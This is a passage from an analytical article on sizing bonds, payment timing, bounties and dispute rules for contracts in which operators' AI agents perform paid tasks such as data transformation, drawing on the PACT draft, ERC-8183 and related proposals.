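$$0.5\,(180 + B) + 0.2\,B \ge 120$$

so the bond must be about 43 USDC. Anyone who simply added the two rates and used a $q$ of 0.7 would conclude that no bond was necessary.

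### Where the rule comes from

Gary Becker's 1968 essay "Crime and Punishment" made the trade-off between the probability of punishment and its severity a standard part of economics. Becker pointed out that catching offenders takes police and court time, whereas a fine mostly transfers money. This suggests keeping the probability of detection low and fines high. The 2008 scheme by Belenkiy and colleagues relies on a similar trade-off. Sharma credits Akaki Mamageishvili and Edward Felten with a version for rollups, systems that process transactions outside a main blockchain and post the results back to it.

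Becker's suggestion works less well for AI agents because the verifier sometimes rejects good work, and with a large bond, each wrongful rejection costs an honest operator a lot of money.

### When the verifier fails good work

Sharma's condition has no term for the false-failure rate, $f$. Adding one is a matter of simple algebra, although the result is not part of PACT. Assume that no money moves before the verdict and that a failed delivery costs the operator both the price and the bond. An honest operator then earns $P - C - f(P + B)$ on average, and a cheat earns $P - q(P + B)$. Honest work pays better only if the difference between $q$ and $f$ is large enough, and the operator will take the job only if honest work earns it something. Together these conditions give the price and bond a lower and an upper limit:

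$$\frac{C}{q - f} \;\le\; P + B \;\le\; \frac{P - C}{f}$$

With a cost of 120 USDC, a $q$ of 0.5 and an $f$ of 0.05, the bond must be at least 87 USDC, compared with 60 when the verifier never fails good work. An honest operator would accept a bond of up to 1,020 USDC, so any amount between 87 and 1,020 works. If $f$ is 0.25, the price and bond together must be at least 480 USDC to deter cheating but at most 240 for an honest operator to accept, so no bond meets both conditions.

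A suitable bond exists only if

$$\frac{f}{q} \le \frac{P - C}{P}$$

The right side is the operator's profit margin, which is one-third in this example. If $q$ is 0.5, the verifier can fail at most one good file in six. A principal with a worse verifier has to offer a higher margin. If $f$ were 0.25, the principal would have to raise both the price and the bond to 240 USDC.

This makes the quality of the test more important than the size of the bond. Of the two random checks of the data transformation described earlier, the one that rejects a file for a single wrong row in a sample of 200 has a $q$ of 0.98, but its $f$ is 0.87 for honest work that only just meets the standard. The operator would therefore need a profit margin of almost 90 per cent. The check that samples 2,000 rows and allows some errors has a $q$ of 0.94 and an $f$ of about 0.01, so a margin of just over 1 per cent is enough.

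Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, reach a similar condition for landowners who are paid to store carbon in soil and can raise the measured amount by drying the soil first. To deter this, the collateral must be at least as large as the landowner's gain divided by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. With false alarms at 5 per cent, the collateral has to be 4.1 times the gain if detection is 29.4 per cent, and 36.8 times the gain if detection is 7.7 per cent. If honest landowners trigger the alarm as often as dishonest ones, no amount of collateral deters manipulation.

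Song and colleagues also prove that this can happen even when no sensor's readings are falsified. If drying the soil shifts all the sensors' readings by the same amount, the readings look exactly like those from soil with more carbon. The remedy is to use sensors that differ from one another in how they respond to moisture. A principal whose acceptance test can't distinguish gamed work from good work likewise needs a different test.

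### Cheaper models, bribes and collusion

The basic condition covers only an operator that does nothing. An operator is more likely to cheat by using a cheaper model, which saves less money but is much harder to detect.

Suppose the cheaper model saves the operator 50 USDC and its files fail the test 15 per cent of the time, while proper work fails 5 per cent of the time. Cheating raises the risk of failure by 10 percentage points. For that added risk to offset the saving, the price and bond together must be at least 500 USDC, so the bond must be at least 320 USDC. That is almost four times the 87 USDC needed to deter a worthless file. The larger bond may not be worth insisting on, however, because if the cheaper model's extra mistakes cost the principal less than 50 USDC per job on average, both sides could gain by agreeing to use that model at a lower price.

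An operator may gain more from bad work than the saved cost. If a competitor of the principal offers 500 USDC for a corrupted file, the gain from cheating rises from 120 to 620 USDC. With a $q$ of 0.5 and no false failures, the necessary bond rises from 60 to 1,060 USDC. The principal usually can't know about such an offer, so a bond based on the price of the job gives little protection against sabotage.

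Collusion can raise or lower the required stake. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposal for holding companies in a supply chain accountable for false records, uses the same ratio of stake to gain, $(1-q)/q$. If several parties split the gain from one lie and each has its own stake, each needs a smaller stake. But if they also cover for one another, the detection probability $q$ falls and the stake has to rise. For example, three parties that share a gain of 180 USDC at a $q$ of 0.5 would each need a stake of 60 USDC. If covering for one another lowers $q$ to 0.2, each needs 240 USDC.

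Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, use detection probabilities to set stakes in a proposed blockchain economy, where agents with different owners divide large projects into tasks. Their formula is

$$\text{stake} = \frac{\text{value at risk}}{\text{detection probability} \times \text{share of the stake taken}}$$

With the standard settings, the stake is about 3.76 times the value at risk. Because the system takes 33 per cent of the stake for a failure, this implies a detection probability of about 0.81. The lowest detection probabilities are zero for a check that only compares hashes, 0.33 for a task that three agents perform and two must agree on, and 0.20 for human review. By the same formula, the stake would have to be about 9 times the value at risk for the repeated task and 15 times for human review, and no stake would be large enough for the hash check.

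These probabilities appear to be assumed rather than measured, so they show how much the stake depends on the chance of detection but not how often anyone would catch a bad agent. Ruan and Zhang also adjust the calculation for coalitions, which matters a great deal for the repeated task because two agents that agree on a wrong answer can outvote the third.

AgentCity's stakes are expensive because the system takes at most a third of a stake as a penalty. An operator compares the gain from cheating with the money it could lose, so the other two-thirds does nothing to deter a single offence. A contract that took the whole deposit could deter the same offence with a deposit a third as large.

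### What a bond costs an honest operator

A bond earns no return while the settlement service holds it, but this costs very little for a short job. Ruan and Zhang assume that an operator could earn 10 per cent a year elsewhere. At that rate, locking up a stake of 4,700 dollars for an eight-hour task costs about 43 cents.

False failures usually cost an honest operator much more than lost returns do. Adding 100 USDC to a bond for a week costs the operator about 0.19 USDC in lost returns at the same 10 per cent, plus 5 USDC in expected penalties if the false-failure rate is 5 per cent. The operator will try to recover this through a higher price or look for work elsewhere. A principal that sets a very large bond to be safe may therefore be left with operators that don't estimate their risks carefully.

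Some honest operators can't afford the bond. A firm that runs 10,000 of these jobs at once would need 1.8 million USDC to post a bond of 180 on each. A small operator that does good work may be unable to post even one large bond. A bond that new operators can't afford also protects established ones from competition.

Ruan and Zhang propose letting agents pool their stakes, with each one losing money in proportion to its contribution. This makes it easier to take part but weakens each agent's incentive to be honest. An operator that contributed a tenth of a 180 USDC bond would lose only 18 USDC by cheating, and the other members would lose the rest. The pool deters cheating only if the members watch one another or can expel a cheat.

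An operator may also take on more liability than it can handle by signing many contracts. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes capping the total penalties an agent could owe across its active contracts. The cap depends on the agent's worst result in three kinds of robustness test and falls as those results get older. This would limit how much work an unreliable agent could accept, but it wouldn't ensure that the operator could pay, because the cap is based on test scores. The scheme is a formal model, and it still needs a deposit or some other source of payment.

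Whoever receives the forfeited money can also come to depend on it. Ruan and Zhang describe a hypothetical month in which the system's treasury collects 20,000 dollars in fees and about 31,000 dollars from slashed stakes. A platform with those finances would lose most of its income if penalties prevented failures, and it would have little reason to reduce false penalties.

### Bonds based on the principal's loss

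The deterrence condition doesn't include the harm that bad work does to the principal. An operator that saves 120 USDC by cheating has the same incentive whether the bad file costs the principal 10 USDC or 10,000. But a bond just large enough to deter cheating may cover very little of the principal's loss when an honest operator makes a mistake.

Suppose a bad file costs the principal 1,000 USDC on top of the price. The table compares four ways of setting the bond when the cost is 120 USDC, $q$ is 0.5 and $f$ is 0.05.

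| Purpose of the bond | Bond | Honest operator's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Deter a worthless file when the cost is known | 87 USDC | 47 USDC |
| Deter a worthless file when the cost is unknown | 220 USDC | 40 USDC |
| Cover the principal's loss when the verifier catches the bad file | 1,000 USDC | 1 USDC |
| Make the cheat's expected forfeit equal to the loss | 2,000 USDC | −49 USDC |

The last row follows a standard result in law and economics. If offenders pay only half the time, the penalty must be twice the harm to make them account for the full harm. In this example, no honest operator would accept the job on those terms. A bond of 1,000 USDC is barely acceptable to an honest operator, and it still leaves the principal uncompensated for every bad file that passes.

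Under PACT, any part of the bond that exceeds the principal's loss goes to a neutral account by default, because a principal that receives more than it lost has a reason to invent failures.

Even a single proposal can leave unclear what amount the bond should be based on. Ruan and Zhang apply their multiple of 3.76 to the value of a whole project in one calculation and to the budget of a single task in another. For a 10,000-dollar project with eight equal tasks, the first method gives a bond of 37,600 dollars and the second gives 4,700. The smaller bond is reasonable if someone can replace a failed task cheaply, but it covers only a fraction of the loss if one failure ruins the project.

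Bahrani, Neuder and Weinberg (2026), in *Adversarial Procurement in Blockchains*, examine how far a small bond can go when the harm is large. In their model, a blockchain needs at least one supplier to produce a cryptographic proof. Checking a proof costs almost nothing, so the only danger is that none arrives. If the supplier's bond equaled the harm from a missing proof minus the cost of one proof, the blockchain would bear the cost of one proof whether or not the supplier delivered. Bahrani and colleagues consider a bond that large infeasible in most situations.

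They instead recommend appointing one supplier that must deliver and a group of backups, each of which delivers with a set probability. Hostile suppliers can refuse to deliver, but they can't predict which honest backups will deliver. Suppose 33 of 100 suppliers are hostile and a failure costs as much as 10,000 proofs. By the model's formulas, the backups alone limit the worst-case expected loss to about the cost of ten proofs. Bonds totalling 5 per cent of the harm across all suppliers reduce this loss by another 47.5 per cent. In a second example, half of 200 suppliers are hostile and a failure costs as much as 20 proofs. Bonds totalling 5 per cent of the harm then reduce the loss by only 4.5 per cent.

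The model is purely theoretical. During an attack, a supplier may lose collateral even though it delivered its own proof, and Bahrani and colleagues acknowledge that this could make suppliers less willing to post it. The model also covers only missing work, whereas AI agents more often deliver work with errors that a test may miss.

A principal can still hire a backup operator. Suppose each operator independently fails to deliver usable data 5 per cent of the time. Hiring a second one lowers the chance of having no usable file from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent. If the second operator charges 180 USDC, hiring it is worthwhile when a failure would cost more than about 3,800 USDC, provided the principal can tell which file is good. For the 1,000 USDC loss in the table, the backup would cost more than the expected loss it prevents.

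### What proof-of-stake networks charge

Proof-of-stake blockchains already slash deposits automatically, so they offer some evidence of how designers set penalties in practice. Alston, Bugge and Lehr (2025), in *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks*, surveyed the proof-of-stake networks among the 100 largest blockchain networks, plus a few others. Most networks take a percentage of the validator's stake. The penalty for signing two conflicting blocks, which may be an attack, is between 4 and 6 per cent on 63 of 75 networks. The penalty for being offline is at most 0.25 per cent on 65 of 79.

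Similar percentages produce very different penalties in dollars. The penalty for double signing is about $1 or less on a fifth of the networks and more than $5,400 on another fifth, with a maximum of $375,600. If a validator could make the same profit from an attack on each network, the penalty would be a serious deterrent on some and almost none on others.

The clustering doesn't show that 5 per cent is the right amount. Many of these networks started from the same software, the Cosmos development kit, and may have copied its settings. Alston and colleagues suggest imitation as one explanation and the networks' similar jobs as another. Some large networks, including Cardano, have no automated penalties for validators. The available records are too limited to test whether larger penalties lead to fewer offences. Sharma calls a bond of 10 per cent of the price "the conventional figure" for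 contracts, and a principal should be as cautious about copying that figure as about copying the 5 per cent.

These percentages would be a poor guide for AI agents even if they worked well for validators. Double signing is easy to prove, so $q$ is close to 1 and a small penalty can be enough. A validator can also lose its place on the network and the income from it. An operator that delivers a bad file faces a much less reliable test and may have no future income from that principal to lose.

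Ethereum increases the penalty when many validators commit the same offence at about the same time, since one party may control them all. A platform for AI agents could usefully copy this by taking more from each bond when several operators return the same wrong file. It would first have to rule out an innocent cause, such as a fault in a library or model they all use.

Most of the networks also make validators wait before withdrawing their stakes, which gives others time to find an offence. Among the 54 networks where the wait is known, it ranges from nothing to 28 days, and a fifth require at least 21 days. The window in Sharma's example is one hour. A longer window would help a principal that discovers faults only when it starts using the data. At a 10 per cent annual return, holding a bond of 180 USDC for 28 days costs the operator about 1.40 USDC.

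### Estimating the detection probability

A principal can estimate $q$ before choosing a bond by sending the verifier the planted bad files described earlier. If the verifier catches 16 out of 20, the estimate is 0.8, which gives a bond of 45 USDC when the operator's cost is unknown. But with so few files, the result could be luck. A verifier that catches only 60 per cent of bad files would catch at least 16 out of 20 about one time in twenty, and a $q$ of 0.6 requires a bond of 120 USDC.

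As when testing an AI judge, the principal should include good files, to estimate $f$, and attempts to fool the test. It should also include the work of cheaper models, because a verifier may catch every empty file but miss this work. Testing more files allows a smaller bond. If the verifier catches 80 out of 100, the cautious estimate of $q$ rises to about 0.72, and the bond falls from 120 USDC to about 70 USDC.

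## Setting the rules for payment and disputes

Even a bond of the right size gives the principal little protection if the payment leaves escrow before anyone finds the fault, or if the forfeited money goes to someone else. The contract therefore has to specify when the operator is paid, how someone can dispute the work, and who gets the money after a failure.

### When the operator receives its pay

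Sharma's draft offers three main payment rules. The table applies them to the 180 USDC data transformation, with its one-hour challenge window.

| Payment rule | When the operator receives the price | What the settlement service still holds during the window | What the rule depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a passed check (the default) | When the verifier reports a pass | The bond | A verifier that catches bad work |
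| After an unchallenged window | One hour after delivery | The price and the bond | Someone who notices a fault within the hour |
| On delivery | At once | The bond | A bond at least as large as the early payment |

A fourth rule, which Sharma calls "unsecured", also pays on delivery but requires no matching bond, so it amounts to lending the operator the price.

Payment after a check can be faster than payment after a window, since the acceptance test might take ten minutes while the window lasts an hour. Payment on delivery would remove the ten-minute wait, but with a detection probability of 0.9 it would raise the necessary bond from 20 to 200 USDC, as shown earlier. With the actual bond of 18 USDC, the settlement service could release only 18 of the 180 USDC on delivery.

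When checks are expensive, a dispute window costs less than checking every job. If a check costs 18 USDC and five jobs in every hundred are disputed, checking only those five costs 90 USDC instead of 1,800. But the saving is real only if someone looks at the other 95 jobs to decide whether to dispute them. Sharma forbids contracts from relying on outside challengers alone, because outsiders have no obligation to look at the work.

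For the data transformation, the principal could use both methods. The verifier would check every file, and the settlement service would hold the price until the window closed. An hour's delay would cost the operator about a fifth of a cent, assuming the money could earn 10 per cent a year. A successful challenge would return the full 180 USDC to the principal. Sharma's rules appear to allow this combination, although they only require a settlement service to support the default.

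An hour is also a short window. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) reports that the major rollups that presume results valid unless challenged allow about a week. This mainly guards against an attack strong enough to undermine Ethereum's own security and keep challenges off the blockchain. The paper studies another threat, in which an attacker bribes the parties that propose new blocks to delay a challenge. Holding 180 USDC for a week would cost the operator about 0.35 USDC.

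Other proposals also require a check before payment. In *TessIndex* (2026), the smart contract releases the escrow only after a group of verifiers agrees that the work is valid. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for outsourced AI training, has a committee check a sample of the training run. If any part of the sample fails, the operator loses its pay and enough of its deposit to cover the committee's fee.

### Presuming the work good

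By contrast, Tomašev and colleagues would presume the work is acceptable unless the principal posts a matching bond to dispute it. They don't specify exactly when the payment leaves escrow. Since a panel can still release or slash the escrowed funds after a dispute, their proposal is closest to paying once the dispute window has passed without a challenge.

This rule is meant mainly for subjective work that is hard to verify, where checking every delivery would mean paying a person each time. Nobody pays for a review when the principal is satisfied, and the matching bond discourages frivolous complaints. However, the principal has to examine the work in time and have enough spare money for the bond.

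A matching bond can also discourage the principal from raising a justified dispute. Suppose the principal recovers its 180 USDC if it wins and forfeits its bond if it loses. With bonds of 18 USDC, disputing is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above 9 per cent, ignoring fees. But if bad work is hard to detect and $q$ is only 0.2, deterrence may require a bond of 720 USDC. The principal would then risk 720 USDC to recover 180, which is worthwhile only if its chance of winning is above 80 per cent. If the winner also received the loser's bond, the threshold would fall to 44 per cent, but Tomašev and colleagues don't say who receives it. Basing the principal's deposit on the cost of the dispute would avoid the problem.

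Transaction fees also matter. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, built a claims system and measured how much computation each claim requires on a blockchain. At the fees they assume for Ethereum, a claim would cost $167 without a dispute and $185 with one, roughly the price of the data transformation. At the much lower fees they measured on a test network, it would cost about six cents.

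Checking the work first is the better default when a test that takes little effort can detect the failures that matter, as with converted records. Presuming the work is good makes more sense for a report or design that the principal will read closely anyway. There is no record of real disputes between AI agents' operators and their clients to support either rule.

### Who receives the money after a failure

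Under the first version of PACT, a cheated principal could recover only the part of the price the operator hadn't yet spent. It received nothing from the bond because Sharma's rules paid the challenger and sent the rest to a neutral account "rather than to any party to the dispute", which excluded the principal too.

The second version sets this order:

1. Any of the price still in escrow goes back to the principal.
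2. A successful challenger recovers its documented costs from the verification fund.
3. The bond makes good the principal's loss, up to a limit set by the contract.
4. The challenger receives a bounty from what remains of the bond.
5. Anything left goes to a neutral account, or to the principal if the contract provides for that.

The limit in step 3 depends on a term called the restitution basis. If the basis is "released", the limit is the amount that has already left escrow. If it is "price", the limit is the full price. The 180 USDC contract uses "released".

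### Three ways the 180 USDC contract can fail

If the verifier rejects the file before payment, the principal gets its 180 USDC back. Nothing has left escrow, so the limit on restitution is zero, and there is no challenger to reward. On the most natural reading, the entire 18 USDC bond then goes to the neutral account, so the agent's side pays a penalty but the principal receives nothing for the delay.

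In the second case, the verifier passes the file, the operator receives 180 USDC, and someone proves a fault within the hour. The escrow is now empty, so the principal recovers only the 18 USDC in the bond and loses the other 162. An operator that did no work keeps those 162 USDC, minus its small contribution to the verification fund. If it had spent 120 USDC doing the job honestly, it would have earned 60. Cheating is therefore still more profitable than honest work, even when someone proves it, if the proof comes after payment.

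In the third case, the deadline passes and the agent has delivered nothing. The principal gets its 180 USDC back, and the settlement service must slash the bond "to the extent of" the restitution basis. Under the "released" basis, that extent is zero because no money has been released, so the agent's side forfeits nothing. Sharma suggests that a large enough bond would make sending nothing worse than sending bad work, but under this basis the bond's size does not change the forfeit.

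The draft has no rule for returning the bond after a missed deadline either. Its rule for returning bonds covers only contracts that end as "final" or "settled", and this one ends as "abandoned". A sensible settlement service would presumably return the 18 USDC anyway.

| Case | Principal's loss of the price | Paid to the principal from the bond | Forfeited by the agent's side |
|---|---|---|---|
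| Failure before payment | 0 | 0 | 18 USDC |
| Failure proven after payment | 162 USDC | 18 USDC | 18 USDC |
| No delivery | 0 | 0 | 0, but no rule returns the bond |

An operator whose file will probably fail is therefore better off sending nothing. This saves the verifier some work, but if the settlement service then returns the bond, operators can sign many contracts and abandon the unprofitable ones without penalty.

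The draft's sample record doesn't clearly follow from these rules. It describes a contract with a recorded delivery, 0.00 settled, 18.00 restituted and 18.00 slashed. Under the "released" basis, the 18 cannot come from a failure before payment, because the limit would be zero. It could come from a failure proven after payment, but only if "settled", which the draft doesn't define, excludes the 180 USDC the operator received.

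Changing the basis to "price" would make the record work for a failure before payment, but only if the settlement service applied the limit literally. The principal would then receive 198 USDC after paying 180. But Sharma describes this basis as restoring the full price, which the refund from escrow has already done. A clearer contract would state a fixed sum for late, missing and rejected work, but PACT has no field for one, and a settlement service must reject any field that the draft doesn't define.

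### Bounties and bought silence

A bounty gives outsiders a reason to look for bad work that the verifier passed. Suppose the operator has already received the 180 USDC but can still lose its 18 USDC bond. The contract gives 5 USDC of the bond to whoever proves a fault, but the operator would pay up to 18 USDC to prevent the report. Any bribe between 5 and 18 USDC leaves both the outsider and the operator better off, while the principal loses the 13 USDC it would have received.

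Under PACT's payment order, buying the outsider's silence would cost the operator even less. The principal's claim of 180 USDC comes before the bounty and uses up the entire bond, so the outsider would recover only its costs by reporting and would gain more from even a tiny bribe. A challenge before payment leaves money for a bounty, but the operator then has 198 USDC at stake and can afford a larger bribe.

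A much larger bounty isn't a good solution. Sharma cites the 2008 scheme by Belenkiy and colleagues, in which the bounty must be at least $r/(1-a)$, where $r$ is the pay for the job and $a$ is the accuracy a cheat can reach with a shortcut. For a 180 USDC job, that is at least 180 USDC, and 360 if the shortcut gets half the answers right. The 18 USDC bond couldn't fund either amount. If the bounty equaled everything the operator could lose, the operator would gain nothing from a bribe, but there would be nothing left for the principal, and outsiders would have the strongest reason to invent faults.

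Sharma instead proposes paying the full bounty to every party that independently proves the same fault. The operator then has to bribe each of them, since any one could still report and collect 5 USDC. To save a bond of 18 USDC, it is worth bribing three parties for a little over 15 USDC, but not four for more than 20. *Calyx* (2025), a rollup design, similarly requires a verifier's reward for reporting, minus its costs, to exceed the money at risk divided by the number of known verifiers.

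If all four report, the bond can't cover four bounties of 5 USDC, and the draft has no rule for dividing the shortfall. One outsider could also report the same fault under three names and collect 15 USDC. In *Looking for Attention* (2025), a proposal for monitoring rollups, successful challengers share a single reward, so reporting under extra names earns nothing more. Sharing may also keep much of the protection against bribes, because someone who reports while the others stay silent still collects the whole reward.

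The other remedy is to let the principal challenge the work itself. After payment, a successful challenge gives the principal the whole 18 USDC bond, so it would refuse any smaller bribe, and the operator gains nothing by offering more. Before payment, a successful challenge would return 180 USDC to the principal and cost the operator 198, so both might prefer that the operator privately pay the principal, say, 185. This deal doesn't hurt the principal, but the operator's public record would show a successful job.

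But the principal can refuse a bribe only if it knows about the fault. If only one outsider has found the fault, the operator can pay that outsider before the principal learns of it. Sharma acknowledges that neither remedy prevents this.

An operator that expects to be caught can also report itself under another name. *Hollow Victory* (2025) analyses this attack on rollups and finds that a cheat who controls the winning challenger loses only the part of its deposit that isn't paid out as a reward. If the data transformation contract paid 5 USDC to each challenger before any of the price had left escrow, an operator with three false identities could recover 15 USDC of its 18 USDC deposit. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (2025) proposes destroying part of the deposit so that the cheat always loses something. Paying restitution to the principal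 first has the same effect, provided the operator doesn't also control the principal.

Outsiders may also never check the work. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (2023), the analysis by Mamageishvili and Felten that Sharma cites, includes a model with one validator with a deposit at stake and one outsider without one. In equilibrium, the outsider never checks, although this changes when there are more validators with deposits. When the work involves customer records, outsiders may not be allowed to check it, because they would need to see both the delivered file and the original data.

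In a system simulated by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a customer's claim for compensation can succeed without a ruling unless someone disputes it. When customers inflated their claims and nobody challenged them, losses rose from 3,782 to 18,853 units. This fivefold increase shows how much the design depends on challengers, but it doesn't predict real losses because the researchers chose the size of the inflation.

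### Discouraging worthless challenges

Each challenge that meets PACT's format rules requires an independent evaluation. Someone who challenges every delivery could therefore drain the 0.50 USDC verification fund or overload the settlement service. Requiring a deposit that challengers lose if their challenge fails makes this expensive.

It also deters honest challengers who aren't certain of winning. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate the chance of success at which a challenge breaks even. If a successful challenger earns $b$, an unsuccessful one loses $\gamma b$, and inspecting the work costs $c$, that chance is

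$$p^* = \frac{\gamma + c/b}{1+\gamma}$$

With a reward of 5 USDC, a deposit of 5 USDC and an inspection cost of 0.50 USDC, an outsider needs a 55 per cent chance of winning a challenge to break even. Lowering the deposit to 1 USDC reduces this to 25 per cent, but a spammer then loses only a fifth as much on a worthless challenge.

Sharma's first version required a deposit with every challenge. The second lets the settlement service decide whether to require one, and recommends that a service without deposits limit the number of challenges per challenger and per contract. A challenger can evade the per-challenger limit by using Sybil identities. The operator could exhaust the per-contract limit by filing worthless challenges to its own work, which would block a real one.

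In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026), an agent's provider promises that the agent will follow specified rules, such as emailing only people on an approved list, and sets money aside for violations. To answer a claim, the provider has three days to send the agent's records to the verifier. If the records are missing or don't match the hashes stored earlier, the claimant wins, so the provider can't escape a claim by withholding evidence. If the claim fails, the claimant's deposit goes to the accused side, whereas PACT puts it into the verification fund.

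Hua and colleagues ran 16 test challenges on Base, a live blockchain. The tests show that the software can settle claims there, but they don't show whether the deposit is large enough to stop spam from strangers. Deposits also discourage principals from making false claims, as the next section explains.

### Repairing or replacing the work

A principal that receives 18 USDC from a bond still has no usable file, and may prefer to have the work repaired. PACT's records can list "cured" as an outcome, but its rules don't describe how an agent could correct rejected work.

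Recourse, a system built by Bindschaedler and colleagues, attempts a repair before paying out any money. It covers damage that an agent causes while using tools, such as deleting too many rows from a database. The contract specifies a recovery method in advance, such as restoring a saved copy, and the bond pays only for the damage that remains.

In one simulation, Recourse left 2,470 units of harm uncompensated, compared with 5,000 for a system that only repaired what it could. Bond payments account for 1,198 units of the difference, and the other 1,332 come from Recourse allowing fewer harmful actions. A simulated company that held the money and followed the same payment rules achieved exactly the same result, so the reduction didn't depend on a blockchain.

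If repair isn't possible, the contract can make the defaulting side pay the extra cost of a replacement, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest. If a new auction sets the price at 230 USDC, the first operator owes the extra 50 USDC. This matches the principal's actual cost more closely than a fixed fine does, but a bond of 18 USDC would leave 32 USDC unpaid. The operator also owes nothing if the replacement is cheaper, even if the principal has lost a week. The contract could add a fixed charge for delay, and cap the replacement price so that the principal can't accept an inflated bid at the first operator's expense.

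The contract could instead transfer the job to a backup agent named in advance. Tomašev and colleagues would make the transfer automatic if the first agent misses a deadline for a zero-knowledge proof of its progress. Such proofs take a lot of computation, so a test of partial results is more practical for most work by language models. For a two-day data transformation, the first agent might have to deliver 500,000 acceptable rows by the end of the first day.

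The backup would then have one day to finish. Paying it, say, 10 USDC to stay available would cost far less than paying a second operator 180 USDC to do the whole job in parallel. But a backup can't help if the first agent passes the halfway test and then fails at the deadline. It may also repeat the first agent's mistakes if both use the same model.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that automatic replacement could also pass a task back and forth between agents barely able to do it, or turn one failure into a wave of reassignments across a market. They suggest a waiting period before agents can bid again, fees that rise with frequent reassignment, and smaller changes to reputation after each failure. They would reassign work automatically only if the failure is reversible. If an important task fails irreversibly, the system should stop or call in a person.

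Suppose each agent has a 40 per cent chance of success and needs a day for the job. Three agents in a row will fail about 22 per cent of the time, and the principal will then have lost three days. If the acceptance test is faulty, every replacement will fail, and each may forfeit a bond despite doing good work. A contract could allow one automatic replacement and then require a person to examine the test before a third agent starts.

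## Protecting the agent from the principal

A faulty test can cost an operator its bond even though its agent did good work, and the principal can profit. If the verifier wrongly fails the data transformation, the principal gets its 180 USDC back and may still have a usable file. It also gets the operator's 18 USDC bond if the contract provides for that. People found most of the known ways to cause a wrongful failure by reviewing specifications, so there is better evidence that principals could do this than that they often do.

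### Replacing the test after signature

A principal using the first version of PACT could swap in a harsher acceptance test after signing, fail good work and keep the work anyway, because the contract recorded only the test's web address. The second version also records a hash of the test, so a replaced test no longer matches the contract. A test often consists of several files, so Sharma hashes each file, lists the file names with their hashes, and then hashes the list. Changing any file therefore changes the final hash. Hashing a compressed archive would be simpler, but archives also store details such as times and permissions, so two archives of the same files can have different hashes.

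A hash reveals changes only to the files it covers. If the test fetches a list of valid postcodes from a web service that the principal runs, the principal can make good work fail by changing the list. The contract should therefore include the list and specify the exact software versions, and the verifier should run the test without a network connection.

The principal can also change the input. PACT allows the task description to include a hashed sample of the data, but only the agent's delivery record includes a hash of the full input. That hash stops a challenger from judging the work against data the agent never saw, but the principal can still show a clean sample before signing and send badly damaged records afterwards. To prevent this, both sides could sign a hash of the full input before the operator deposits its bond.

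### Vague criteria and unfair hidden tests

The ERC-8183 standard stores the job description as free text and doesn't require acceptance criteria, so "clean this dataset" is a valid job. Crapis and colleagues also let the principal act as verifier, who can then decide what "clean" means after seeing the file. Sharma requires a definite test or written criteria, with thresholds that software can read. That removes much of the vagueness, but the threshold may still be impossible to meet. An operator can read the test before signing and refuse the job if it is.

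A principal may need to hide the test to prevent gaming, but then the agent can't check whether it matches the description. The hash of a hidden test proves only that the principal chose the test before signing. Suppose the description asks for "a standard date format" and the agent writes 3 April 2025, but the hidden test accepts only 2025-04-03. The file fails even though it fits the description. A dishonest principal could write such a test deliberately, and the hash would still confirm that the verifier had run the agreed test.

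A trial run before signing can expose such a problem. The operator converts a small sample, and the verifier reports whether it passes the hidden test. One trial isn't very informative, because a test that wrongly fails a quarter of good files would still pass a good sample three times out of four. If its errors were independent, it would pass ten such samples in a row only about 6 per cent of the time. But the operator learns something about the hidden test from each result, so the principal has to limit the number of trials. A sample can also be easier than the real data.

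A principal can even use trials to get free work. If it gives 1,000 bidders 1,000 different rows each, it would get all million records converted without hiring anyone. Giving every bidder the same sample prevents this. Sharma recommends synthetic or anonymised samples to avoid exposing private data to bidders who have no contract.

A third party could instead write the hidden test from the description that the operator reads, and show before the parties sign that a reference file passes. The third party has no stake in the result unless it depends on the principal for future business, so both sides should approve it and share its fee. After the verdict, it should show the operator the test, so that the operator can dispute any check that the description doesn't support. Neither PACT nor ERC-8183 specifies trial runs or independent test authors.

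### When nobody reports a result

A principal may be able to avoid paying by not responding. CodeHawks' *Risks of Perpetually Locked Funds in Contract Due to Non-payment by Buyer* (2023), a finding from a code-audit contest, describes an escrow contract that has no time limit. If the parties haven't named an arbiter, only the buyer can release the money, and if it never does so, the money stays locked. The buyer doesn't get the money back either, but it could offer to release the payment in return for a private discount.

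ERC-8183 refunds the principal if a job expires without a decision, so a principal that acts as its own verifier can take the file and wait for its money back. It can also get the money sooner by rejecting the work. In the forum discussion of the standard by Crapis and colleagues, a developer pointed out that an honest operator whose work is rejected this way has no recourse.

A timeout that pays the operator has the opposite problem. Suppose the principal is responsible for checking the file and misses the deadline 40 per cent of the time. An operator that sends an empty file then earns, on average,

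$$0.4 \times 180 - 0.6 \times 18 = 61.20$$

This is slightly more than the 60 USDC it would earn by spending 120 on honest work.

| Rule | What happens to the price if nobody reports a result after delivery | Who can exploit this |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow with no arbiter or time limit | It stays locked | A principal that demands a discount |
| ERC-8183 | The principal gets it back | A principal that verifies its own work |
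| PACT, payment after an unchallenged window | The operator receives it | An operator that delivers bad work |
| PACT, payment after a check | The draft has no rule | Either side, if it can persuade the verifier to delay |

The last row describes a gap in PACT's default payment rule. Sharma sets a deadline for delivery but doesn't say what happens if the verifier never reports, so the price and the bond could both stay locked.

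A better contract would make the outcome depend on who failed to act. If the agent delivers nothing, the principal should get a refund. If the agent delivers and the principal fails to object in time, the contract should pay the operator. If an independent verifier doesn't respond, neither side is at fault, so the contract should appoint a backup verifier and extend the deadline.

Developers can build some of this on ERC-8183, because the verifier can be a smart contract. The contract could approve the work on the third day unless someone has submitted a failing test result, and the job could be set to expire on the fifth. Another developer, discussing the standard by Crapis and colleagues, suggested that the verifier post its decision in a smart contract and that anyone be allowed to carry it out. An operator could then trigger its own payment, but only after the verifier had reached a decision.

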